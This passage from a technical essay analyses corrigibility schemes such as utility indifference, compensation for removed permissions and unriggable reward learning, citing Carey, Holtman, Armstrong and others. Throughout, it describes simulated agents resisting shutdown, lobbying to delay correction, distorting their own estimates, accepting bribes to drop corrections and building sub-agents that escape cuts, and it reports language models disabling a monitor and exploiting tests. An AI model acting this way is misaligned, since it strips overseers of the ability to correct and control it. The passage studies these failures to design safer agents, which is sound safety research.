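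### Errors that add up

Suppose the agent receives 0.5 too much for each cut. It ends with 10.5 after a joint cut and 11 after two separate ones, so it would give up any amount of work less than 0.5 units to have the joint cut split in two. After a hundred small cuts, it would end with 60. If it receives 0.5 too little for each cut, it prefers a joint cut to two separate ones, and no cut to either.

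Errors accumulate in this way when the compensation for each cut is estimated separately. If compensation is instead the difference between the estimated values of the states before and after a cut, errors in the intermediate states cancel. Suppose the agent estimates the value of its work at 10.5 with both permissions, 6.2 with only web access, 4.9 with only code execution and 2 with neither. Total compensation is then 8.5 on every route, paid as 5.6 + 2.9 if web access is removed first, 4.3 + 4.2 if code execution is removed first, and a single 8.5 if both are removed together. The agent still gains 0.5 from losing both permissions, so it isn't indifferent to losing them, but it has no reason to prefer one complete route to another.

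A designer should therefore calculate the end of one cut and the start of the next from the same estimate. But the agent must revise that estimate if it learns something relevant between the cuts, and each revision can introduce a new error.

Designers sometimes get the amount wrong on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete its corrective reward without expecting to lose anything, so it has no reason to protect that reward. To make the correction more stable, they suggest multiplying the term for the new reward by 1 − ε, for a small ε. The wristband robot would then keep a fraction ε of its expected income from drinks. Giving everyone a wristband brings in 99/200 more from drinks but adds 1/600 in penalties, so the robot goes back to doing it if ε is above 1/297, or about 0.34%.

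### Avoiding the place where cuts happen

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies small games in which an AI system has a 10% chance of starting with a faulty reward function. In half of those cases, the system heads for an outcome that leaves people 50 units worse off. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, more than people could gain from the game. The system always obeys a shutdown instruction if it is in a state with a shutdown button, but it can take a route around that state.

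If Carey gave the system a large reward for shutting down, it shut down even when its reward function was correct, and people gained nothing. Carey then set the reward for shutdown equal to what the system, once at the button, would expect from continuing. If going around the button left the system very slightly worse off, it went to the button and obeyed, and people could get an expected 0.9 units. If going around left it very slightly better off, it avoided the button, and no human strategy had a positive expected result. Carey considers the second case just as realistic, because the system might find another use for the button's hardware.

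Permissions raise the same problem. Compensation gives the agent equal value before and after a cut, but not equal value inside and outside the operator's reach. If moving to a server that the operator can't control brings the agent an extra 0.1 units, it expects 10.1 units from moving and 10 from staying.

The designer could also compensate the agent for that difference, but the agent would then be exactly indifferent, and Carey points out that its choice would often be undefined. If the agent always let people break the tie, it would defer to them whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

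Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that utility indifference makes an agent obey the shutdown instructions it receives, and benefit the user, under four conditions:

- An agent that plans as if no shutdown were coming still leaves people able to notice when they should stop it.
- Whatever it does before the instruction, it remains able to shut down, along with any agents it has created.
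- Both possible instructions always have some probability.
- Shutting down does no harm.

The first two are strong assumptions, since compensation gives the agent no reason to make them true. Carey and Everitt also analyse *causal indifference*, which uses no compensation. The agent scores each plan twice, as if someone had imposed the shutdown instruction from outside and as if someone had imposed the instruction to continue, then adds the scores. It has no motive to influence the instruction, but it has a motive to remain able to follow it.

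### A simulated car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each step. A petrol car earns 2 units until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. People press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

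Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman first tried to remove the motive by changing the reward for electric cars after the press. At one level of lobbying power, the agent stopped lobbying when this reward was 2, but lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and for an earlier one at 2.5. Holtman then had the agent calculate the payment itself at the moment of the press:

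f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

R_N is the normal reward and R_S is the reward after the press. Each value is what an agent with that reward would expect from the current state. With this correction, the agent never lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power compared.

It matters when the agent calculates the payment. Holtman also tested a variant of the correction that Soares and colleagues had studied. This variant calculates both values from the step before the press. If the agent builds nine petrol cars in that step, they count as 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, which adds an unintended bonus of 36. Discounting makes the bonus worth more if it comes sooner, so an agent with enough lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press.

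The earlier correction also encouraged gambling. Holtman let the agent build a small arm that would press the button if the agent lost a bet, and then stake one step's production on that bet. With the earlier correction, the agent took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning, whereas with Holtman's it needed at least an even chance. It was still willing to build the arm, because this used no resources.

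Holtman's agent also has Carey's problem. If disabling the button reduced that step's production by 1%, the agent left it alone. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and if production rose by 1%, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it. Holtman proposes building the system so that interfering with the button always uses substantial resources. For permissions, the agent might have to break strong encryption before it could block a cut.

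Compensation also doesn't ensure that the agent will preserve it. In another simulation, an outsider offered the agent free petrol cars if it removed the correction from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it required 5,006 cars to accept. Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make the agent devote many resources to protection against remote dangers, such as meteorites, and pay off anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

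### Distorting the estimate

The agent calculates its compensation from its own estimates, so it can gain by changing them. Suppose it knows that it will soon lose both permissions. If it alters its estimator to value its work at 12 with both permissions and 1 with neither, it receives 11 instead of 8. Its remaining work is still worth 2, so it ends with 13 instead of 10. The agent needs the estimator for later decisions, which limits how far it can distort it. But it gains from the distortion only if a cut comes, so it now has a motive to bring one about.

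Holtman found a related fault while trying to prove the correction sound. The proof works only if nothing in the world responds to which reward function the agent is running. Otherwise, the agent can build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent running R_S alone. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent keeps its combined reward function after the press. But it does go off in the imagined world the agent uses to calculate V(R_S), which lowers that value and raises the agent's compensation. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

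Holtman's repair keeps the combined reward function in the imagined worlds too, so the device has nothing to detect. The proof then assumes only that the agent's best actions leave its reward function unchanged. The simulated bribe violates that assumption, and the repair doesn't stop the agent from distorting its estimates in other ways.

*Double indifference* adds a second layer of compensation, which the agent receives when it changes its estimator. The current estimator forecasts all future compensation twice, once using its own calculations and once using the new estimator's. The agent receives the first forecast minus the second. In the example, this is 8 − 11 = −3, which brings the agent's total back to 10.

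The second layer covers only the effect on compensation. If it also cancelled the effect on the agent's work, the agent would have no reason to adopt a more accurate estimator. The second payment is often zero. This happens if the current estimator's expectation of any future estimate equals its present estimate, as it does for an agent that learns without bias.

Double indifference requires the current estimator to predict its own future estimates and those of its replacement, and the forecasts must add up to a finite amount. Almost any action could change the estimator indirectly, so the agent has to include the second compensation term in every decision. If the current estimator is already wrong, that term preserves its errors.

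### Doing without compensation

*Corrigibility Transformation* notes that a later version of Holtman's method runs into difficulty if the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. Its own method does not compensate the agent. The designer first lets the agent refuse any change without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent one. The agent then scores each action by the value that action would have if the agent refused all changes, whether or not it actually refuses. Finally, the agent gets a small bonus δ for accepting.

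For the agent with two permissions, ordinary work scores 10 if the agent refuses cuts and 10 + δ if it accepts them. Using up 1 unit of work to prevent a cut scores at most 9 + δ. So for any positive δ, the agent works normally and accepts cuts. The designer doesn't have to balance one value exactly against another. Because the agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept cuts, whether or not one comes, splitting a cut in two earns it nothing extra.

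The agent receives its score after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out. If the action would tamper with the estimator, the tampering comes too late to affect that score. This works only because the agent cares about nothing beyond the current score. The future affects its choices only through the predictions that produce the score, so those predictions have to be accurate.

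The paper also tests a version of the method that only gives language models instructions. Three models worked on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to do so in their reasoning. They disabled the monitor in 73.4% of cases when the instructions told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable it, but in 1.0% when the instructions described the transformed goal instead. They exploited the tests at about the same rate under both sets of instructions, in roughly nine cases out of ten.

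## Keeping expected value constant when more cuts may come

When an agent works and learns between cuts, exact compensation keeps only its average total constant, and a single run can end above or below that average. A specification can still require that nothing the agent does to the cuts changes the average, a requirement modeled on a rule about beliefs.

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its name. Before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities you might hold afterwards must equal the probability you hold now. The essay's example is the witch trials, where a suspect who fled proved her guilt and one who stayed proved it too. If flight is evidence of guilt, staying has to be evidence of innocence. For a hypothesis H and an observation that will turn out to be o or not-o,

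P(H | o)P(o) + P(H | not-o)P(not-o) = P(H)

The rule also applies to an agent's forecast of further cuts. An agent that has only web access left, and expects with probability 0.3 to lose that too, values its state at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Tomorrow the operator will publish a schedule that is equally likely to move the probability to 0.1 or to 0.5. The agent will then value its state at 5.6 or 4, which still averages 4.8, so it has no reason to avoid reading the schedule. If it knew that the schedule would bring bad news, it should already have lowered that value.

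### Cake or Death

Armstrong wanted the same property for agents that learn what to value. Such an agent gives each candidate utility function u a probability P(C(u)) of being the correct one. *Conservation of expected ethics* is the condition that

E[P(C(u)) after action a] = P(C(u))

for every u and every a. An answer from the programmers may change the agent's values completely, but the agent can't take an action that it expects to push them in a particular direction.

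In this example, an agent is evenly divided between two utility functions, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers, whose answer settles which function it should use. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, the two answers are equally likely, and it will bake a cake after one and cause three deaths after the other. A naive agent scores both results by its present, divided values, so asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, and it doesn't ask.

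The agent's mistake is judging its future actions by its present values. If it used the values it will hold by then, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But using present values also has an advantage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who concluded that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. Such an agent has no motive to swap its goal for an easier one, but for the same reason it resists people who want to change the goal.

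Using future values isn't enough either. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because the agent will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay divided until it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would instead give something up to get the answer. Conservation of expected ethics requires an agent that is certain of the answer to value only cake already, so not asking is also worth 1. This removes the motive to avoid the answer or to seek it.

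An agent that suspects its operator wants a tool switched off is in the same position. It gains by not finding out whether this is true, as long as it can act on its old values until someone tells it otherwise.

### Why the condition must hold given every fact

Armstrong then found a case that satisfies the condition and still goes wrong. The agent knows that it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and someone will tell it which is which before it acts. With divided values, it will make three of the easy thing, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose that asking about values would bring the answer "the moral option is the hard one". The agent would then make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it avoids asking.

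The probability that cake is correct is one half whether the agent asks or not, because the situation treats cake and death alike. But *if cake is the easy option*, asking moves that probability from one half to 0, and if cake is the hard option, asking moves it to 1. The two shifts cancel in the average. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h) after action a] = P(C(u) | h)

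An agent that knows what answer it would get must then believe, even without asking, that death is wrong if death is easy. It will make the hard thing either way, so it gains nothing by avoiding the answer.

Armstrong had no method for building an agent that meets this condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful unless designers restrict the facts it covers. Such an agent does not seek to learn about values for its own sake, and asks about them only when the answer would help it decide. If a designer adds an extra reward for asking, the equality no longer holds, and the agent may then avoid people who would make it unlearn something.

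### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, restated the problem for agents that learn a reward function while they act on it. In their framework a learning process is a rule that assigns, to each complete history h, a probability P(R | h) for each reward function R. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives the *expected reward function*

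e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the average of e over the ways the history may continue is the same for every policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, and the history serves only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments.

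In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking earns 10 and medicine earns 1, so the child would find it easier to do well as a banker. The properties of this rule depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Asking the mother | Asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | banker or doctor, evenly | banker or doctor, evenly | uninfluenceable |
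| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | banker or doctor, evenly | banker or doctor, evenly | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

With the last belief the child isn't learning anything, and simply picks a career by picking a parent.

The proof for the middle case uses the environment in which the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Once the mother has said banker, the child is certain of banking, even though the father's answer is still unknown. Every environment that fits what the child has heard, including this one, must therefore assign banking a probability of 1. But once the father has said doctor, the child is certain of medicine, so the same environment must assign banking a probability of 0, and no fixed assignment can meet both requirements.

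Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because beliefs about the environment obey conservation of expected evidence whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the individual reward functions of that uninfluenceable process can be strange. In the child's case, when both parents would say banker, the reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

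An unriggable process has an expected reward function after every partial history too, since the average doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Grouping the possible futures by the next observation o shows that, for any action a,

e(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) e(h·a·o)

This makes e a martingale, like the valuation of a compensated agent that works and forecasts accurately.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose actions that are worse under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose a child's mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 in either career. The child asks her anyway, because it would earn 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of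 its reward functions.

### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts next to the father on the west, money on the north and a stethoscope on the south. The mother is two squares to the east. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Until the agent has asked someone, it gives each career a weight of one half. They trained the agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up.

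They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* one, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The idea works for any learning process. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing the note does not change what the agent is told to maximise.

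The table gives the standard agent's reward by its own reckoning and by the mother's answer, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as correct.

| Expected answers | What the standard agent does | Own reckoning | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
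| All four pairs equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent takes four extra turns to get an answer it already knows, because its objective becomes certain only when it receives the answer. In the second row, it also knows the answer but avoids receiving it. The third process is unriggable, but the agent still loses more than half of the correct reward by asking whoever is nearer.

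Applied to permissions, the counterfactual method suggests that the agent should aim to work under the restrictions the operator would have chosen if the agent hadn't tried to affect the choice. The difficulty is specifying that imagined case.

### Three quantities to conserve

Armstrong's 2015 condition conserves the *probability* of each objective. Unriggability is slightly weaker because it conserves only the *expected objective*. For example, a process could replace an even chance of a banking or medicine objective with the certainty of a reward function that gives each a weight of one half. This would change the probabilities but not the expected reward function.

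Neither condition keeps the *expected value* of the agent's situation constant. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, each career has an average probability of one half whether the agent asks or not, but by its own calculation the agent expects 5.2 if it asks the father and 4.9 if it goes straight for the money. The agent should gain from asking in this way, because an answer helps it choose.

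A cut in permissions usually changes an agent's means of pursuing its objective but not the objective itself. Conserving the objective therefore does nothing to stop the agent from resisting, so the designer has to conserve expected value. For example, an agent that values its work at 10 before a cut and 2 after it has a strong motive to block the cut, even though its objective is stable.

### Timing a cut

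Let V_t be the agent's expected total at step t, including work already done and any compensation received. Expected value is conserved if

E[V_{t+1} | history, action] = V_t

If expected value had to stay constant whatever the agent did, the agent would be as willing to waste its work as to do it. We therefore require constant expected value only across actions that affect whether and when cuts come, and assume that the agent otherwise works as well as it can.

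Under certain conditions, the optional stopping theorem implies that an agent cannot gain in expectation by timing cuts, for instance by delaying one until it learns something or provoking one at a favourable moment. A *stopping time* T is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. If V is a martingale, the theorem gives E[V_T] = V_0 for every such rule.

The agent in the earlier example has received 4 for losing code execution and is about to learn whether its web work is worth 8 or 4, with equal probability. The table compares three plans for the loss of web access, all with exact compensation.

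| Plan | If the figure is 8 | If the figure is 4 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the second cut forward, before learning the figure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delay the cut until after learning the figure | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Provoke the cut only if the figure is 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

Without compensation, the agent would end up with 2 under the first plan and an average of 6 if it avoided the cut altogether, so it would delay for as long as it could.

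In lecture slides for a course at MIT, Wu (2015) lists conditions for the theorem. Any one of these is enough:

- The stopping time has a fixed upper limit.
- The stopping time is finite with probability 1, and the size of V never exceeds some random quantity with a finite average. A fixed bound on V is the simplest case.
- V changes by no more than a fixed amount at each step, and the expected stopping time is finite.

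The theorem needs these conditions because an agent could otherwise gain from a series of removals that each conserve expected value. Suppose the operator keeps removing and restoring a permission, and a fair coin toss decides whether each removal raises or lowers the agent's total by a stake. The stake starts at 1 and doubles after every loss. An agent that provokes removals until its first win always finishes 1 ahead, because the win covers all its earlier losses and adds 1. If the operator allows at most ten removals, the agent finishes 1 ahead with probability 1,023/1,024 and 1,023 behind with probability 1/1,024, so its average gain is zero.

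Keeping the stake at 1 doesn't solve the problem by itself. An agent that stops as soon as it is 1 ahead will eventually get there with probability 1, although the expected number of removals is infinite. A specification that lets operators restore permissions should therefore include either a deadline for the task, which is easier to check, or a bound on the agent's total.

Real estimates will keep expected value only approximately constant. If the expected change at each step is at most ε in size, and the plan lasts at most n steps, the expected result is within nε of the starting value. For example, if the error is at most 0.05 at each of ten cuts and zero between them, no plan for timing the cuts can raise the expected value by more than 0.5 above the starting value. An agent that gives up more than 0.5 to influence its cuts has some other motive, or larger errors than its designer thought.

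### Conservation without path independence

An evaluation can satisfy conservation without path independence, or path independence without conservation. For example, the uncompensated value of the agent's work is a potential, so it falls by 8 in total on every route from both permissions to neither. But it isn't conserved, because it falls at every cut, and the agent would give something up to avoid each one.

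An example of the opposite case is a fully compensated agent with a total of 10 that gains or loses 1 at every cut, depending on a fair coin toss. Its expected value stays constant, so no plan for timing the cuts can raise it. However, the agent ends with 11 or 9 after a joint cut, and with 12, 10 or 8 after two separate cuts. Two runs can end in the same state with different totals, even if they followed the same route. Because the average is the same for all routes, an agent that cares only about averages has no motive to choose between them.

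Requiring both path independence and conservation of expected value leaves very little freedom. Under path independence, the value of each cut is the difference in some potential between the permission sets before and after it. If the agent can bring about a particular cut with certainty, conservation makes that difference zero. If it can do so for every cut, the potential is the same for all permission sets, and the agent is indifferent to every cut in every run. A designer who finds this too rigid can require equality only on average, not in each run, as compensation does when the agent learns between cuts.

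### An objective that is conserved and reversed

Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess game that shows how little a constant average may guarantee. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if its own side loses. Reversing leaves the probability of "white should win" at one half because the coin is fair, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and throws the game.

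Uninfluenceability rules out this reversal. How the coin will land is a fact about the environment, and an uninfluenceable process must assign the same reward to that fact whatever the agent does. Here, when the coin lands heads, the reward is "white should win" if the agent leaves it alone and "black should win" if the agent reverses it. Armstrong's stronger condition of 2015 also rules out the reversal, because it changes the probability of "white should win", given heads, from 1 to 0.

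The post *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random. If the robot knows neither answer, and all pairs of answers are equally likely, its learning process is unriggable. If someone tells it what the adult will say, the process becomes riggable, because the robot can now choose between a known answer and a random one. A process can be unriggable only because the agent is ignorant, so it may become riggable as the agent gets better at predicting its operator, even if the learning rule stays the same.

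### Fixed objectives and changing people

Uninfluenceability also does not guarantee good behavior. *Reward function learning* warns that a process is uninfluenceable if it never learns anything, if it finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite, or if it always obeys the infant.

Even a fixed objective can reward manipulation. Suppose a designer permanently sets the objective as the number of times the operator smiles. The agent cannot change that objective, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the operator. Uninfluenceability protects only the choice of objective, not the people whom the objective measures. Likewise, an agent whose expected value stays constant across cuts has no motive to influence its restrictions, but it may still deceive its operator about its work if its task reward depends on the operator's opinion.

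The definition also assumes that there is a fact about the environment to learn. According to *Reward function learning*, anything that involves human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. A reply in the discussion below the post explains that when an AI asks people what they want, it learns about their preferences, but the people also discover their own preferences and form new ones, and nobody can cleanly separate these three processes.

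*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem. In one of its examples, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original preferences give the first exposure a score of −100, but his new preferences give each later one a score of 100. A system that scores every step by Bob's preferences at that step will therefore expose him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. Scoring by his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. The paper compares eight ways of defining the objective, and each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many settings only inaction is optimal.

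Operators change their minds about permissions too, often for good reasons such as a security incident. An agent that deferred only to the operator's first opinion would have to treat every later cut as a mistake. For permissions, it seems better to let the operator change the restrictions freely and to keep the agent's expected value constant with each change.

### Bad news in one piece or in several

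So far the agent has maximised expected utility, and people often don't. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studied decision makers who care whether uncertainty ends all at once or in stages. The axiom that normally excludes this is *reduction*. It lets a person multiply out the stages of a lottery and consider only the final probabilities. Dillenberger replaces it with two assumptions:

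- *Time neutrality*: the person doesn't care when the uncertainty ends, as long as it ends in a single stage.
- *Recursivity*: a person who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a larger lottery with p as one of its outcomes to the same lottery with q in that place.

Under these assumptions, a person always prefers to learn the result at once exactly when their choices satisfy *negative certainty independence*. Under this condition, a gamble that the person considers at least as good as a sure prize remains so when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The condition is weaker than the independence axiom of classical utility theory, and allows a pattern that psychologists have often observed. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice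 only divides the chances of winning by four, so the independence axiom would require anyone who preferred the sure 3,000 to prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 too.

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion gives preferences of this kind. Suppose an agent gives disappointing outcomes 1.5 times the weight of others, so the worse side of a fair coin gets a weight of 0.6 and the better side 0.4. If one toss decides whether it keeps both permissions, worth 10, or loses both, which leaves 2, it values its situation at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. If the operator instead tosses three coins one after another and goes by the majority, the chance of keeping the permissions is still one half, but an agent that works backwards through the tosses values its situation at only 4.82. With 101 tosses, the value falls to about 2.2. Dillenberger proves that, for a broad class of preferences, some way of splitting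 a lottery into stages brings its value arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

This agent would give up 0.38 units of work to have the operator decide by one toss instead of three. Its forecasts are sound, since its chance of keeping the permissions after the first of three tosses is either three quarters or one quarter, which averages one half. But its valuation is then either 7.12 or 3.28, which averages 5.2, compared with 4.82 before the toss. The agent's expected value can therefore change even when its probabilities are conserved, and the operator can no longer rely on the optional stopping theorem. The agent may also refuse to read a schedule that settles only part of the question, if it can't use the information.

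People behave somewhat like this. Dillenberger cites an experiment by Bellemare, Krause, Kröger and Zhang, whose subjects committed to the same investment in each of three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result after every draw invested less than those who would hear only the final one. But some evidence on losses conflicts with negative certainty independence. Cuts in permissions are losses, so it's hard to predict which way an agent with human-like attitudes to risk would lean. A designer can exclude both tendencies by requiring reduction, so that the agent values a series of possible cuts only by the probabilities of its possible final outcomes. Combined with recursivity, reduction restores the full independence axiom.

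## Keeping the agent able to plan

An agent can satisfy path independence and still be useless. It has no reason to avoid harm along the way if it values only the state it ends in, and if it is indifferent to being restricted, it has no reason to prepare for that.

### What full path-obliviousness gives up

Under path-obliviousness, the utility of a trajectory depends only on its first and last states. Suppose an agent is writing a report and needs data from a small website. It can read the pages slowly, or send so many requests that the website goes down for an hour. If the website has recovered by the time the agent finishes, both methods lead to the same state, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the quicker method makes the report even slightly better, the agent takes the website down.

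Work that ends in the same state it started in also scores zero. An agent that keeps a server running for a day, for example, gets no credit because the server was running at both the start and the end.

A designer can recover these goals by recording more in the state, such as the hours of downtime the agent has caused or the hours of service it has provided. The state already reflects some of what the agent has done, such as spending money, which lowers an account balance. But with each extra record, some routes that would have ended in the same state end in different ones, so the requirement no longer compares them. An ordinary reward doesn't need these records, because it can subtract 1 when the website goes down, and the agent can then forget the event.

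### Applying the requirement to cuts alone

The designer can avoid these losses by requiring path independence only across cuts. Let *w* be the state of the work, and let S and S′ be the permission sets before and after a cut. The utility of a trajectory is then

u(τ) = Σ r(t) + Σ [φ(w, S′) − φ(w, S)]

The first sum runs over the agent's own steps and contains ordinary task rewards, including penalties for side effects. The second runs over authorised cuts and restorations. For any fixed *w*, the second sum depends only on the first and last permission sets, so the order and number of the cuts don't affect it. The agent can be given a penalty of 1 for taking down a website, but not a penalty of 1 per cut, which still fails the loop test.

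This utility is additive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that an agent with additive utility can ignore the known parts of a trajectory while optimising the rest. After a cut, the agent can use standard algorithms to plan from its present state without consulting its history.

The agent may still have a practical reason to prefer one cut to two. If it loses 0.2 units of work to each interruption while it revises its plan, it gets less done with two cuts than with one. The requirement permits this preference, which the operator would usually share, because the two routes end in different states.

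Task rewards make planning possible, but they also bring back the agent's motive to resist restrictions. If φ is constant, a restriction doesn't affect the score directly, but the agent still has a reason to avoid it because it would lose the reward from the work it could no longer do. If φ exactly compensates for that lost reward, the agent no longer has this reason to resist, but it also stops planning for the loss.

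### Two jobs and a cut

Suppose the agent can take on one of two jobs. The long job takes five steps and is worth 10, and the short job takes two steps and is worth 6. An unfinished job is worth nothing. After step three, the operator will remove both permissions, which ends all work.

An agent that expects exact compensation starts the long job. It expects 10 from its work just before the cut and nothing just after, so it receives 10 in compensation. The short job would have earned it 6 and no compensation, because the cut would have prevented nothing. The agent has done as well as possible by its own measure, but it has delivered no work.

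An agent without compensation that foresees the cut does the short job and delivers 6. It can also work out that two more steps would let it finish the long job, so it would give up anything less than 4 units to delay the cut by two steps, but nothing to delay it by one.

The agent can therefore use the same forecast to prepare for a cut or to resist it. To choose the short job, it needs to know what each job is worth if the cut comes on time. Once it also knows what each job is worth if the cut comes later, it can work out how much it would gain by delaying the cut.

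Preparation reduces the motive to resist. If the cut comes with probability *q*, the long job is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the agent prefers the short job when *q* is above 0.4. To remove the risk, it would give up to 10*q* or 4, whichever is less. Without the short job, it would give up to 10*q*, which is 10 if the cut is certain.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a similar conflict. An agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but one that treats every setback as an obstacle to overcome will treat a shutdown order the same way. A network outage and a withdrawal of web access may leave an agent able to do exactly the same work. It should look for a way around the outage but accept the withdrawal, so it has to know whether the loss of access was authorised.

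Some definitions of good behaviour rule out preparing for a restriction as well as resisting it. *Corrigibility Transformation* defines *interruptible* goals as corrigible goals for which the possibility of an interruption never changes the set of best actions. An agent that switches to the short job because a cut may come doesn't have such a goal. The definition allows an update at any step, with any effect on what follows, so it covers repeated partial cuts as well as shutdown. The paper's own method also rules out the switch in this example, because it scores the jobs as if the agent would refuse every change, which gives the long job 10 and the short job 6.

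Armstrong mentions in passing that compensation can also be reversed, so that the agent behaves as if the shutdown always worked instead of as if it never could. The table compares the results for the two jobs.

| Agent | Job it starts | Work delivered if the cut comes | Work delivered if it doesn't | Most it would give up for a two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual compensation | long | 0 | 10 | 0 |
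| Reversed compensation | short | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| No compensation, certain of the cut | short | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The reversed rule delivers more work on average if the probability of the cut is above 0.4. But if the cut would come at the end of step one, before the agent could finish either job, every plan would have the same value and the agent would have no reason to work.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

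The agent that starts the long job makes the same mistake as Armstrong's agent, which waits for a better chance to serve its current objective but has a new objective by the time the chance comes. Armstrong accepts that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Indifference requires this, though he concedes it may be undesirable.

With partial cuts, the neglect can ruin the work that remains. Suppose the operator is about to remove code execution, which leaves web work worth 6. The agent has notes that it would need only if it had to work without code execution, and deleting them would speed up its present work, a gain worth 0.1. If it keeps the notes, it receives 4 in compensation and has web work worth 6, for a total of 10. If it deletes them, it receives 10.1 in compensation but can't do the web work. It deletes them because 10.1 is more than 10.

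Armstrong's rule has the same effect at every step in a sequence of changes, so an agent that faces repeated cuts always plans as if it will keep its current permissions. Even after ninety-nine small cuts, it does not prepare for the hundredth.

The agent also neglects the mechanism that makes it correctable. Armstrong reports this finding from Soares and colleagues, as do Carey and Everitt. A utility-indifferent agent need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid building agents that can't be corrected. If renewing the connection to the permission server uses 0.1 units of work, the agent lets the connection lapse, because its total is 10 whether or not a cut can reach it.

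The same arithmetic applies if the agent builds a sub-agent with web access that the operator's cuts don't affect. After a joint cut, the sub-agent can still do the 4 units of web work, so 6 units of work remain instead of 2. The compensation falls from 8 to 4, and the total is still 10. The agent is therefore indifferent between a sub-agent that obeys cuts and one that escapes them, and builds whichever is easier. An enforcement system that derives each sub-agent's permissions from its parent's can stop sub-agents from escaping cuts, but only if they run inside the system.

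### Letting the agent foresee a cut it can't influence

To prepare without resisting, an agent has to plan for a cut while treating its timing as fixed. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does this for a single shutdown instruction. It chooses the policy that maximises

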